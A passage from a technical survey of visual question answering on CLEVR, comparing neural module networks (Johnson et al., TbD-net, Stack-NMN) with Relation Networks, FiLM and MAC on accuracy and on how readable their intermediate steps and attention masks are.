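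The program names both the operation and the exact attribute. *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* points out that `Filter[red]` and `Filter[green]` are different modules in this system, which brings the total to 39, compared with 12 in the End-to-End Module Network. The paper reports that the whole system has 40.4 million weights.

Earlier teams had designed each type of module for its purpose, but Johnson and colleagues gave all their one-input modules the same design, a standard component called a residual block. The block takes in a feature map with 128 numbers, or channels, in each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. It computes a change to this map with two layers of small filters, adds the change to the original, and sets negative values in the result to zero. Modules with two inputs, such as `intersect` or `equal_color`, first stack the two maps and compress them from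 256 channels to 128. Every module outputs a map of the same size, so any module can connect to any other. A classifier turns the final map into an answer.

A residual block adds to its input, so it can easily pass information along unchanged. A `filter_shape[cube]` module therefore does not have to erase the spheres. It could mark the cubes in a few channels and keep everything else, leaving later modules to use the marks. A mask on this grid contains 196 numbers and a feature map contains 25,088, so a feature map has much more room for information that the module's name does not describe. It is also not something a person can read by looking at it, as they could a mask. Mascharka and colleagues judged that these changes solved the accuracy problem of module networks "at the cost of losing model transparency".

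### Three stages of training

To train generator and modules together without programs, the only tool is again REINFORCE, this time with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. Johnson and colleagues found this difficult in practice, and Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, report that the system does not converge at all without expert layouts. The original team therefore trained it in three stages:

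1. The generator learns from a small set of questions with their correct programs.
2. The generator stays fixed while the modules learn from all the questions and answers, using the programs it predicts.
3. REINFORCE trains both parts together on questions and answers alone.

When every question has a correct program, the first two stages are enough, and the team can train the two parts separately. The table compares the results with those of people and of an attention network that has a more powerful final classifier.

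| CLEVR accuracy (%) | All | Count | "Fewer than" | Color of one object | Compare colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 73.2 | 59.7 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| 9,000 programs | 88.6 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| 18,000 programs | 95.4 | 90.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| 700,000 programs | 96.9 | 92.7 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 |

Trained on 18,000 programs, the system scored within 1.5 points of what it scored with all 700,000. CLEVR has about 450,000 distinct programs, so the generator had seen at most 4% of them and could not have memorized the rest. With about 20,000, the generator predicted nearly every program exactly, so on this dataset the program reliably shows how the system interpreted the question. With 9,000, the system was weak at numerical comparison and did worse than the attention network on "fewer than" questions.

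The 13-point lead over the End-to-End Module Network may not come entirely from the generic modules, because the two systems differ in other ways. Johnson and colleagues used image features from a newer and deeper network. Their programs also contain more supervision, as Hu and colleagues noted in 2018. A program that contains `filter_color[red]` specifies both the operation and the color, while an expert layout for the End-to-End Module Network contains only `filter`, and the system has to learn which word goes with it. Modules that pass only masks later reached higher scores with the same program generator, so wide feature maps were not essential either.

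### Questions written by people

CLEVR's questions come from templates, which may make them easy to translate into programs. To test the system on freer language, Johnson and colleagues collected CLEVR-Humans. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw CLEVR images and wrote questions that would be hard for a smart robot, using only questions whose answers were among those in CLEVR. Three other workers answered each question, and the team removed questions that most of the three got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing. Examples on the project page include "What shape is the object reflected in the blue cylinder?" and "What number of cylinders share the same color?"

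The version trained with 18,000 programs scored 54.0% on these questions without further training. The team then used REINFORCE to fine-tune only the program generator, without correct programs to learn from, and accuracy rose to 66.6%. The modules did not change, so the whole gain came from better programs. The attention network rose from 50.4% to 57.6%, and a network that never receives the image rose from 27.5% to 36.5%.

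Because the programs were readable, Johnson and colleagues could see that the generator had learned to translate "box", a word that CLEVR never uses, into the module for cubes. They could also see that some programs matched the question exactly, some came close, and others appeared to have nothing to do with it. Part of the trouble is that some questions need operations that no module performs. "What color is the object with a unique shape?", for example, needs a test for whether a shape is unique. A loop that counts the objects of each shape could express this, but the program language has no loops, and the team left learning such programs to future work. People also use "left" and "right" more loosely than CLEVR's geometric definitions, and modules that stay fixed cannot adapt to that.

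A later module network had the same problem. *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* reports that it scored 66.35% on CLEVR-Humans after fine-tuning, almost the same as this system.

### Do the modules perform their intended functions?

A 128-channel feature map has no natural brightness to display, so Johnson and colleagues made pictures from gradients. If *F*ₖ is the list of numbers in cell *k* of the final feature map, and *s*ₐ is the score that the classifier gives to answer *a*, the brightness of the cell is

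‖∂(Σ *s*ₐ)/∂*F*ₖ‖,

which is the sensitivity of the summed scores to a small change in that cell. To illustrate successive steps of reasoning, the team used a series of questions, each with one more module than the last, and made a picture for each.

The bright regions fell on the objects that the questions described, even for complicated descriptions. When Johnson and colleagues replaced a single module, changing purple to blue, left to right, or "and" to "or", both the answer and the bright regions changed drastically. The researchers concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions", though training never specified what any individual module should output.

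Mascharka and colleagues object to using such pictures for the intermediate steps of a program. They made a gradient picture of a module network's intermediate output at the point where it should have selected a brown cylinder. When they changed a later module from `query_color` to `query_size`, the picture changed too. Let *F* be the intermediate output and *g* everything that comes after it, so that the summed score is *g*(*F*). The picture shows the slope of *g* at *F*. Changing a later module changes *g* and therefore the slope, even though *F* is unchanged. Because the picture depends partly on the later steps, one cannot use it to check whether an earlier module worked correctly.

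This does not invalidate the pictures that Johnson and colleagues published. They all come from the final feature map, where Mascharka and colleagues accept that gradients can give reasonable pictures. But each picture comes from a different, complete program, so the series does not show the stages of a single run. The pictures also show where the classifier is sensitive, but not what the features contain.

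Swapping modules gives stronger evidence because it shows the effect of changing one part of the system. If the answer changes in the expected way when `left` replaces `right`, the two modules must be doing different things, and probably things related to their names. But they may not do only what their names say. A module for purple might let some gray objects through, and the swap would look the same as long as later modules ignored them. Johnson and colleagues also reported only a handful of examples and did not measure how often swaps worked. In discussing tests on new combinations of attributes, they point out that if a system is never shown a red cube, its training does not push it to learn that "red" refers to color and not to shape.

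The faulty `filter_size(large)` module from the earlier example selects the small green sphere instead of the large gray one. In the End-to-End Module Network, which passes masks between its modules, this error would appear as a bright patch over the wrong sphere. In the system built by Johnson and colleagues, the program would be correct, the answer would be "blue", and the gradient picture of the final map would most likely be bright over the blue cube, as if every module had worked.

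## 2017–2018: general-purpose networks match module networks on CLEVR

In the spring of 2017, the CLEVR results seemed to favor built-in structure. Johnson and colleagues reached 96.9% with named modules and full programs, far ahead of every network they tested without modules. They argued that for complex reasoning "it might be necessary to explicitly incorporate compositional reasoning in the model structure". Within a year, three teams got similar or better scores from networks that had no named modules and learned only from images, questions and answers.

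### Relation Networks

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, noted that earlier networks did worst on questions that compare or count objects. Their Relation Network therefore compares every part of the image with every other part. A small convolutional network turns the image into a grid, and each cell gets a tag with its position. If *o*ᵢ is the list of numbers in cell *i* and *q* is a recurrent network's encoding of the question, the answer is

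*a* = *f*(Σᵢⱼ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ, *q*)),

where *f* and *g* are ordinary small networks and the sum runs over all pairs of cells. The same *g* handles every pair, so it has to learn "to the right of" only once and not separately for each pair of places. With the team's settings the grid is 8 by 8, which makes 4,096 pairs. Santoro and colleagues call the cells "objects", but a cell can hold background, part of a sphere or bits of two things.

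In the running example, the relevant pair is the large metal sphere and the blue cube. The function *g* could output a code for "blue" for that pair and nearly zero for all others, and *f* would then only have to decode the sum. The formula allows this solution but does not require it. This approach cannot work for a question that links four objects in a chain, because no single pair contains the whole chain, so *f* or the image network has to do the remaining reasoning.

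The Relation Network scored 95.5% on CLEVR, about the same as the module network trained with 18,000 programs. But a person can inspect very little of how it reaches an answer. It sums thousands of vectors in one operation, so it has no sequence of steps to examine, and it produces no attention mask.

### FiLM

A team based mainly in Montreal then dropped the pairwise comparison too. In *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors*, Perez, de Vries and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption that visual reasoning "calls for a specialized architecture". They let the question adjust batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales each channel of a feature map, in a plain convolutional network. The network scored 97.6%. In *FiLM*, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) showed that the adjustment also works away from the normalization layer. They called it feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM)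 and scored 97.7% with it.

If *F*_c is channel *c* of the feature map, a FiLM layer computes

FiLM(*F*_c) = γ_c *F*_c + β_c,

where a recurrent network computes the numbers γ_c and β_c from the question. Both are the same for every cell of the grid. Suppose a channel has the value 2 over gray objects and 0 everywhere else. Setting γ and β to 0 switches the channel off. Setting γ to −1 and β to 1 gives −1 over gray objects and 1 elsewhere, and because the next operation sets negative values to zero, the channel now marks everything that is *not* gray.

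The full network has four residual blocks with 128 channels each, so the question acts on the image through just 1,024 numbers. These blocks closely resemble the modules that Johnson and colleagues used. Both systems also pass on feature maps of the same size and can start from the same pretrained image features. But FiLM runs the same four blocks in the same order for every question and changes only the scaling and shifting, while the module network rearranges its modules. Because the two systems are otherwise so similar, FiLM's higher score is good evidence that the rearranging was unnecessary on CLEVR.

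FiLM has no masks, but Perez and colleagues plotted where its final evidence comes from. The last stage keeps only the largest value of each channel over the whole grid, so they marked the cells that supplied those values. These cells were mostly on the object in question, or on all the objects the question mentions, though less accurately when the answer was wrong. The plots show which locations the network uses at the end, but not the order of the steps before that.

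### What FiLM's parameters encode

Perez and colleagues also found that the values of γ ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at zero. The question therefore switches many channels off and amplifies a few. When they replaced every γ in the trained network with its average over the training questions, accuracy fell by 65.4 points, compared with only 1.0 point when they did the same for β.

The researchers plotted the parameters for 3,000 questions on a plane, with similar sets of parameters close together. In the first FiLM layer of a six-block network, questions that ask for a color lay near questions that compare colors. In the last layer, these two types were farther apart, and questions that compare shapes, sizes or materials lay together. The earlier paper describes such patterns as "a sort of function-based modularity", which the network learned without any modules in its design.

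The plots show how the network sorts questions, not what it does to the image, because the parameters depend only on the question. In the earlier paper, some counting questions appeared among the "is there" questions, and their answers turned out to be 0 or 1. The part of the network that computes the parameters never receives the image, so it was presumably reacting to detailed descriptions that rarely fit more than one object. The network also doesn't need the progression from attributes to question types. With a single FiLM layer in the first block and none in the other three, it still scored 97.3% on the validation questions, compared with an average of 97.4% for the full design.

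Arithmetic on the parameters does work to some extent. The team trained a network on the version of CLEVR in which no cube is cyan. They then took the parameters for "How many cyan spheres are there?", added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The resulting parameters let the network count cyan cubes correctly. This method could be applied to about a third of the questions with new color combinations, and it raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7%. This suggests that color and shape are partly separable in the parameters, though far from completely.

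The team also built a version that processes each cell separately and has no position tags, so no information can pass between cells before the final stage. It still scored 95.3%, so the pretrained features in each cell must already describe much of the cell's surroundings. In any system that uses such features, an attention mask that is bright only over the blue cube may also let through information about the cube's neighbors.

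### MAC

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, wanted explicit steps without a fixed set of modules. Their MAC network, short for memory, attention and composition, runs a chain of identical cells, normally twelve, that share the same learned weights. Each cell has three units:

1. The **control unit** selects words. It computes *c*ᵢ = Σ αᵢₛ*w*ₛ, where *w*ₛ represents word *s* of the question in its context. The weights α depend on the whole question and on the previous control state *c*ᵢ₋₁.
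2. The **read unit** selects places in the image. It computes *r*ᵢ = Σ ρᵢₖ*v*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is the list of image features in grid cell *k*. The weights ρ depend on how well each grid cell fits both the selected words and the previous result *m*ᵢ₋₁.
3. The **write unit** updates the result with *m*ᵢ = *W*[*r*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ₋₁] + *b*, where *W* and *b* are learned.

A classifier then turns the last result and the question into an answer. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the whole network from answers alone, without REINFORCE. MAC scored 98.9% on CLEVR. With only a tenth of the training questions it scored 85.5%, while an attention network, FiLM and Johnson and colleagues' module network all scored between 49% and 55%. Built-in structure evidently still helped when data were scarce, even though MAC's structure is a single unnamed step, repeated.

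MAC exposes much more of its computation than the other two networks do. Each cell produces a set of weights over the words and a mask over the image. In one published example, the question leads from a tiny blue block to a sphere in front of it and then to a purple cylinder, and the masks of three successive cells fall on these objects in that order. The masks are also part of the computation, because the read unit passes on only an average of the image features weighted by the mask. An image location with zero weight therefore contributes nothing at that step.

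But none of the steps has a name. Suppose that, in the running example, one cell puts weight on "right" and "cube" and its mask covers the blue cube. A person might describe this as `relate(right)` followed by `filter_shape(cube)`, but that would be a guess. Without a named operation, nobody can check whether the mask is wrong, as they could if a mask from `filter_size(large)` covered a small sphere. The result *m*ᵢ is a list of 512 numbers that a person cannot read. Many of the published masks also come from networks with three, four or six cells, which are easier to follow than the twelve-cell network that produced the main scores. Hu and colleagues later asked people to compare MAC's steps with those of a module network.

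### Questions written by people

The networks without modules had a larger advantage on CLEVR-Humans, the set of freely worded questions about CLEVR images. Santoro and colleagues did not report a score on it.

| Accuracy (%) | Programs in training | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans, before fine-tuning | CLEVR-Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | none | 73.2 | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Module network (Johnson and colleagues) | 18,000 | 95.4 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
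| FiLM | none | 97.7 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | none | 98.9 | 57.4 | 81.5 |

The last three systems were within four points of each other before fine-tuning, so most of their final difference came from how well they adapted. For both FiLM and the module network, the researchers retrained only the part that processes the question. In the module network, that part can only rearrange existing modules, whereas in FiLM it can set 1,024 numbers to any values, including combinations that no CLEVR question required. Perez and colleagues suggest that this flexibility explains FiLM's larger gain.

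A drawback of general-purpose networks is that their failures are harder to trace. When asked which shape would be most common if all cubical objects were removed, FiLM answered "rubber". In a module network, one could at least check whether the program caused the error.

### Why the simpler networks worked

Malinowski and Doersch (2018), in *The Visual QA Devil in the Details*, found that accuracy depended on attaching the question to each cell of the image grid before processing the cells, a simpler cause than the designs each team had credited. They built a plain network that does this, processes each cell separately, adds up the results and picks an answer. It scored 95.5%, the same as the Relation Network, without comparing pairs of cells. When they attached the question only after processing the cells, accuracy dropped to 58.0%. The same change lowered a Relation Network variant's accuracy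 from 98.8% to 57.2%.

This casts doubt on how researchers had interpreted the CLEVR results of early 2017. The older networks may have failed because they combined the question with the image too late or too superficially, rather than because they lacked compositional structure.

### Testing FiLM one skill at a time

CLEVR mixes many kinds of question, so a high score does not show how well a network handles each kind alone. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, tested FiLM on separate kinds of statement using ShapeWorld, a program that generates images of flat colored shapes and statements about them. The network labels each statement true or false, so guessing gives about 50%. For each kind of statement, they trained a new FiLM network on 500,000 examples. The test images also included numbers of objects and combinations of shape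 and color that were absent from the training images.

| Kind of statement | Familiar scenes (%) | Test scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existence ("There is a red square.") | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Two statements joined by "and", "or" or "if" | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Number ("At least two shapes are green.") | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Proportion ("More than half the pentagons are red.") | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Left, right, above or below, with only two objects | 85.1 | 61.3 |
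| Relations among many objects | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Superlatives ("The lowermost yellow shape is a circle.") | 50.8 | 50.2 |

FiLM learned nothing when trained only on relational statements, even though CLEVR is full of them. It reached about 95% accuracy on them when it was first trained on the two-object scenes. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start could also work, but only in the right proportions. Accuracy on the mixture stayed at chance when the simple statements made up 45% or 60% of the data. Kuhnle and colleagues suspect that CLEVR's easy questions similarly help networks learn its hard ones.

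The failure depends on the experimental setup and is not a fixed limit of FiLM's design. The researchers used the default settings and stopped after 100,000 training steps. A follow-up, *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2019), used a different image network and no more than ten shapes per image. FiLM then reached about 97% on statements such as "The leftmost circle is gray", without starting on easier examples, but still only 77% on statements of the form "X is to the left of Y". The follow-up also found that the Relation Network did no better than Malinowski and Doersch's plain network once both had position tags, so the pairwise comparison added nothing there either.

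In *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2018) tested FiLM on statements about whether more than half the shapes have some property. With randomly placed shapes, FiLM was right 100% of the time when one group was twice as large as the other, but only 85% of the time when the ratio was 7 to 8. People's accuracy declines in the same gradual way when they see a scene too briefly to count. FiLM was apparently estimating amounts, though someone who saw only its correct answers might assume it counted.

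### What a CLEVR score is worth

These results show that a network does not need named modules or program annotations to be accurate on CLEVR. They do not establish that accuracy on CLEVR is a good measure of reasoning. When Johnson and colleagues released the dataset, they warned that it "is not an end goal in itself" and pointed out that a hand-built system with knowledge of the CLEVR world might score well and be useless elsewhere.

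Some of the errors support that caution. FiLM's precursor correctly counted two yellow and two cyan objects in one image, but answered "no" to each of three questions asking whether there were more yellow things than cyan things, fewer, or the same number. Written code that compares the two counts would return "yes" for exactly one of these questions.

High CLEVR scores also did not carry over to photographs. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2019), in *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models*, gave several networks the same kind of detected image regions. MAC scored 98.0% on CLEVR but 54.4% on VQA v2, where a network designed for photographs scored 67.4%. (The later datasets SQOOP and CLOSURE test a different weakness, the handling of new combinations of familiar words.)

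In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) trained an adversarial network to move objects in CLEVR scenes so that the tested system changed its answer while the correct answer stayed the same. When the adversary trained on sets of ten questions, FiLM's average accuracy fell from 96.2% to 83.9% and the Relation Network's from 93.2% to 80.5%. The module network built by Johnson and colleagues fell by a similar amount, from 96.9% to 84.3%. When the adversary had to learn to fool a system on a thousand questions at once, accuracy fell by less than three points. The two most accurate systems, the module network by Mascharka and colleagues and MDETR, a later network without named modules, lost only five or six points on the sets of ten. Having modules therefore does not explain which systems lost less accuracy.

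## 2018: modules that pass only attention masks

In early 2018, module networks with readable steps were still less accurate on CLEVR. The End-to-End Module Network, which produces attention masks that people can view, scored 13 points below Johnson and colleagues' module network, which uses unreadable feature maps. Mascharka and colleagues, most of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, wanted both accuracy and readable steps. For their Transparency by Design network (TbD-net), they reused the program generator and list of operations from the more accurate system but designed new modules. Every step that selects part of the image must pass on its result as a single attention mask.

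"Transparency by Design" calls a network transparent if a person can examine each module's output and understand at a high level what the module did. An output is interpretable if it highlights the right part of the image. Lipton's standard is stricter because it requires a person to understand the mechanism. The weights inside a TbD-net module are as opaque as those in any other network.

### Seven kinds of module

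A pretrained network supplies the image features, and a small shared network reduces them to 128 numbers for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. Most modules receive these features directly, so they cannot be lost over a long chain of steps.

| Module | Input | Output | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | features, mask | mask | keep the things with one property, such as metal |
| Relate | features, mask | mask | select the region left of, right of, behind or in front of an object |
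| Same | features, mask | mask | select the other objects that share a property |
| And | two masks | mask | keep what is bright in both |
| Or | two masks | mask | keep what is bright in either |
| Query | features, mask | feature map | read off a property, count, or test whether anything is there |
| Compare | two feature maps | feature map | compare two properties or two numbers |

CLEVR's `filter` functions become Attention modules. An Attention module first multiplies all 128 numbers in each cell by the mask's value there, so cells where the mask is zero become all zeros, whatever the image contains. Two layers of 3-by-3 filters process the result, and a last filter reduces it to one number per cell. These numbers form the new mask. The first module in a chain receives a mask of ones. Mascharka and colleagues stress that their modules have to use the mask, whereas a network with optional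 attention can learn to ignore it.

In each cell, the And module takes the smaller of two mask values and the Or module takes the larger, as in the End-to-End Module Network, so training cannot change what either module does.

Relate has to carry information across the picture, because an object on the far left can determine what counts as "to the right". An ordinary 3-by-3 filter combines a cell with its immediate neighbors. A dilated filter leaves gaps between the nine cells it combines, so it reaches further with the same number of weights. Relate stacks five such layers with spacings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1, which together reach 16 cells in every direction. That covers the whole 14-by-14 grid from any starting point, but only a little more than half the width of the 28-by-28 grid that the team adopted later.

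Same is the most complicated module. The team first gave it a design like Relate's, which did poorly, they believe because it had no way to keep track of which object the others should match. The final version finds the brightest cell *i* in the incoming mask and compares its features with those of every cell *j*:

new mask in cell *j* = sigmoid(Σ *w*_c *F*_ci *F*_cj + *u* *m*ⱼ + *b*).

Here *F*_ci is the value of channel *c* in cell *i*, *m*ⱼ is the old mask, and *w*, *u* and *b* are learned. If some channels are active only over blue things, `same_color can` give those channels large weights, and the new mask will be high over every blue object. In CLEVR an object does not count as the same color as itself, and the term *u* *m*ⱼ lets the module lower the mask over the object it started from.

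Query and Compare output 128-channel feature maps, and a classifier turns the last one into an answer. A person can therefore follow a TbD-net's steps until it has selected the relevant objects, but not after that.

### Why the masks have no fixed total

TbD-net's masks, like those of the first module network, do not have to add up to one. Most attention networks used a softmax, which forces the weights to add up to one, so an object's brightness in the mask depends on what else is in the picture. In an example from Mascharka and colleagues, a network that looks for cars can give a single car a weight of 1, but if there are two cars, each gets one half. In a module network this would affect the computation as well as the mask's appearance. The next module multiplies the features by the mask, so a second car would halve the features of the first.

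TbD-net instead applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), to each cell's score *x*. This gives each cell a value between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other cells, so two cars can both be fully bright. The sigmoid also helps the And module, which takes the smaller of two masks' values at each cell. With a softmax, a mask that covers four objects would give each of them about 0.25. An object with a value of 1 in the other mask would then get only about 0.25 from And, even though it belongs to both sets.

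### The running example, mask by mask

Mascharka and colleagues motivate their design with the running example's question, "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" From left to right, the scene contains a small yellow rubber cube, a large gray metal sphere, a small green metal sphere and a large blue rubber cube.

| Step | Module | Incoming mask | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
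| 1 | `filter_shape[sphere]` | all ones | bright over both spheres |
| 2 | `filter_material[metal]` | from step 1 | bright over both spheres |
| 3 | `filter_size[large]` | from step 2 | bright over the gray sphere |
| 4 | `relate[right]` | from step 3 | bright over everything right of the gray sphere |
| 5 | `filter_shape[cube]` | from step 4 | bright over the blue cube |
| 6 | `query_color` | from step 5 | a feature map that encodes "blue" |

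CLEVR's `unique` function has no module of its own. Step 4 also differs from its symbolic counterpart, which would return a list of two objects. `relate[right]` instead highlights a whole region, including bare ground, and step 5 finds the cube within it.

A reader could see from the step 3 mask that the `filter_size[large]` module is faulty, even when the answer is right. The design also makes it much harder for the last module to produce an answer without using its mask. If the question asked about the cube to the *left* of the sphere, the step 5 mask should be dark over the blue cube, so `query_color` would receive almost nothing from that part of the image.

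TbD-net also lets the question affect the answer only through the program. It lacks the recurrent network that could supply an answer from the wording alone in the 2016 networks. Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, consider this restriction important for keeping programs meaningful. They argue that in the End-to-End Module Network, information about the question leaked to the answer through the word weights, so the program no longer had to account for the answer. This would explain why the network produced mismatched layouts when it learned without expert layouts.

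### Finding faults by looking at the masks

The first version of TbD-net scored 98.7% on CLEVR, but its attention masks had faint brightness scattered over the background. The team thinks this brightness persisted because the background contains no objects. The Query modules could therefore ignore it, so the modules that produced it received no error signal.

They therefore added an L1 penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the total brightness of all the masks. A weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ was enough to clear most of the background while the right objects stayed bright.

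The masks also showed that the grid was too coarse to separate objects that stood close together. In one published example, the network had to look behind a blue rubber object and in front of a large cyan cylinder. On the 14-by-14 grid, the selected region was blurry and the network answered "sphere". With features from an earlier layer of the pretrained network, which form a 28-by-28 grid, the region was sharper and the network correctly answered "cylinder". The finer grid takes more memory. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues warn users of their code that the largest file of training features grows from 53 to 105 gigabytes.

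With both changes, accuracy rose to 99.1%. Five training runs also averaged 99.1% on the validation questions, with a standard deviation of 0.07. MAC scored slightly lower, at 98.9%, but learned without any programs.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article *New artificial intelligence system solves problems through human reasoning* credits the improvement to transparency, because the masks let the researchers "see where things went wrong". That explanation is fair for the finer grid. The penalty made the masks easier to read, but it lowered accuracy slightly, from 98.7% to 98.5%, when the team added it alone. The team reported no version with the finer grid and no penalty, so the penalty's effect on the final score is unknown.

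### Scoring the masks

Mascharka and colleagues measured the accuracy of their attention masks, whereas earlier papers on module networks had only shown a few good-looking examples. They used CLEVR's generator to make 10,000 questions and 1,000 new images in which the exact outline of every object is known. For each Attention module in each program, they checked whether the center of mass of each bright region (the average position of its cells, weighted by brightness) fell on an object that the module should have selected. Precision is the share of bright regions that fell on a correct object, and recall is the share of correct objects that the network found.

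| Version | CLEVR accuracy (%) | Counting questions (%) | Mask recall | Mask precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 96.8 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| With penalty | 98.5 | 96.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| With penalty and 28×28 grid | 99.1 | 97.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The original network's low precision came mostly from brightness in the background. When only brightness on objects was counted, precision was 0.95. Still, the network answered 98.7% of questions correctly with most of its bright regions in the wrong place, so high accuracy does not guarantee readable masks.

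The penalty changed the network's computation as well as making the masks look cleaner, because the modules pass these masks to each other. Researchers calculate a gradient picture, by contrast, after the network has run.

A mask can pass this measure without matching the object's shape. A mask that covers only one corner of a cube passes, and so does one that spills evenly onto the ground on all sides, because its center is still on the cube.

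### A cube module that missed a cyan cube

The masks were most informative when the network failed. Mascharka and colleagues trained a TbD-net on condition A of CLEVR-CoGenT, where cubes and cylinders never share a color. On condition B, which swaps the colors of the two shapes, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. To find out why, the team measured how often the network correctly identified shapes and colors in pairings it had and had not seen in training.

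| Probability of a correct identification | Shape, familiar (A) | Shape, swapped (B) | Color, familiar (A) | Color, swapped (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| After further training on B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Shape recognition had collapsed, while color recognition had barely suffered. The masks for one image show the same pattern. The cube module highlighted a gray cube and a blue cube but missed a cyan one, a combination absent from its training data, and it placed some attention on a brown cylinder. The brown module correctly highlighted both a brown sphere and the brown cylinder, though its training data contained no brown cylinders.

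The training images probably explain the difference. Brown things in condition A include both cubes and spheres, so the module for brown has to work for more than one shape, but a cube module can use color to tell cubes from cylinders. "Cube" and "cube in one of four colors" describe exactly the same objects in condition A, so a mask score measured only there could not distinguish between them, however high it was.

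Because the network's steps were named, the team could identify the shape modules as the cause of the drop to 75.4%. Without named steps, the drop would have had many possible causes. *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* supports this diagnosis. Its module network scored 100% on both CLEVR and CLEVR-CoGenT when given perfect descriptions of the objects instead of image features, so carrying out the programs was evidently not the difficulty.

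Further training on 30,000 questions from condition B raised shape recognition on the swapped pairings to 0.81 but lowered it on the original pairings from 0.90 to 0.77. The repair was therefore incomplete, although Mascharka and colleagues write that it "rectifies the entanglement".

### How much the masks explain

The mask scores cover only the Attention modules, the simplest modules that learn anything. The evidence for Relate and Same is a handful of printed examples, and Query and Compare output no masks to score. Mascharka and colleagues do not see the missing masks as a problem, because an idea like "what shape" does not correspond to any place in an image. This defense is reasonable for `query_shape` but weaker for `count`, which is also a Query module. Counted objects can be pointed to in the image, but TbD-net shows only the mask that goes into the count.

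A counting module that also receives image features can correct a mask that includes too much. If `filter_color[red]` left a gray cube half bright, `count` could learn to leave that cube out, just as the Query modules learned to ignore the background. The answer would be right, so the filter would never improve. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues found that a flexible counting module in a different module network made the modules before it less faithful, even with correct programs.

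The test conditions were also favorable. CLEVR's objects are simple solids on plain ground, and the team trained the modules on the correct program for every question. The program generator supplied the programs only at test time. Vedantam and colleagues later showed that modules of this design need much less annotation. They paired 1,000 training questions with programs, 0.143% of the total, and their best run scored 97.73% on the CLEVR test questions, compared with 75.71% for the training method of Johnson and colleagues under the same restriction. However, their system learned the general form of programs from the full set of training programs, without the matching questions. They checked the system's answers and programs but did not score its masks.

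A more basic limitation is that the mask score measures where a mask is bright but doesn't test how that brightness affects the answer. One could test this by replacing a mask. In the running example, replacing the mask from step 5 with one that covers the yellow cube should change the answer to "yellow". Johnson and colleagues swapped modules and saw the answers change, but Mascharka and colleagues reported no comparable experiment. The design makes the outcome fairly predictable, since a dark cell passes on nothing. But a faint cell passes on a little, and later layers can amplify it. A mask on the finer grid has 784 values, enough to carry faint signals that a person would not notice. The penalty discourages such signals but doesn't rule them out.

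Mouselinos and colleagues instead changed the scene, using an adversary to move its objects. TbD-net lost little accuracy on average, but on the worst set of ten questions it fell from 100% to 69%. TbD-net and MDETR were most vulnerable on questions about counting and existence, which the researchers attributed to the complexity of such questions. TbD-net answers these questions with a Query module. Moving the objects also altered the attention maps of every system except MDETR, so some of TbD-net's errors may begin in the masks, where a person could see them.

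A module network's steps can also be made visible without narrow masks. In *CLEVR-Ref+*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) kept the wide feature maps of Johnson and colleagues but changed the task. Their network receives a phrase such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere" and has to mark those objects in the image. A final module, Segment, learns to turn the last feature map into a mask. When the researchers attached the trained Segment module to earlier steps, it produced clear masks there too, although it had learned only from final outputs. Such a mask shows that the right objects can be recovered from the feature map at that step. The next module may not rely on that information, however, because it also receives the map's other contents, whereas an Attention module in TbD-net passes on only its mask.

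## 2018: soft programs and a test of what people understand

TbD-net learned from a correct program for every training question, and its designers judged its transparency themselves. Ronghang Hu, Jacob Andreas, Trevor Darrell and Kate Saenko built the Stack Neural Module Network (Stack-NMN), which can learn its layouts from answers alone, without REINFORCE. They then paid people to look at the steps it displayed, to test whether the steps meant anything to them. They knew of no earlier study that had tested this for such networks.

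### Running every module at once

Earlier module networks had to pick one module at each step, and ordinary training cannot adjust that choice. Stack-NMN instead runs all nine of its modules at every step and mixes their results in proportions that training can adjust gradually.

A controller much like MAC's control unit sets the proportions. At each step it combines an encoding of the whole question with the words it used at the previous step. From this it computes a weight *w*ₘ for each module *m*, with the weights adding up to one, and a weight αₛ for each word *s* of the question. All the modules then receive the same text input,

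*c* = Σ αₛ*h*ₛ,

where *h*ₛ is the state of a recurrent network at word *s*.

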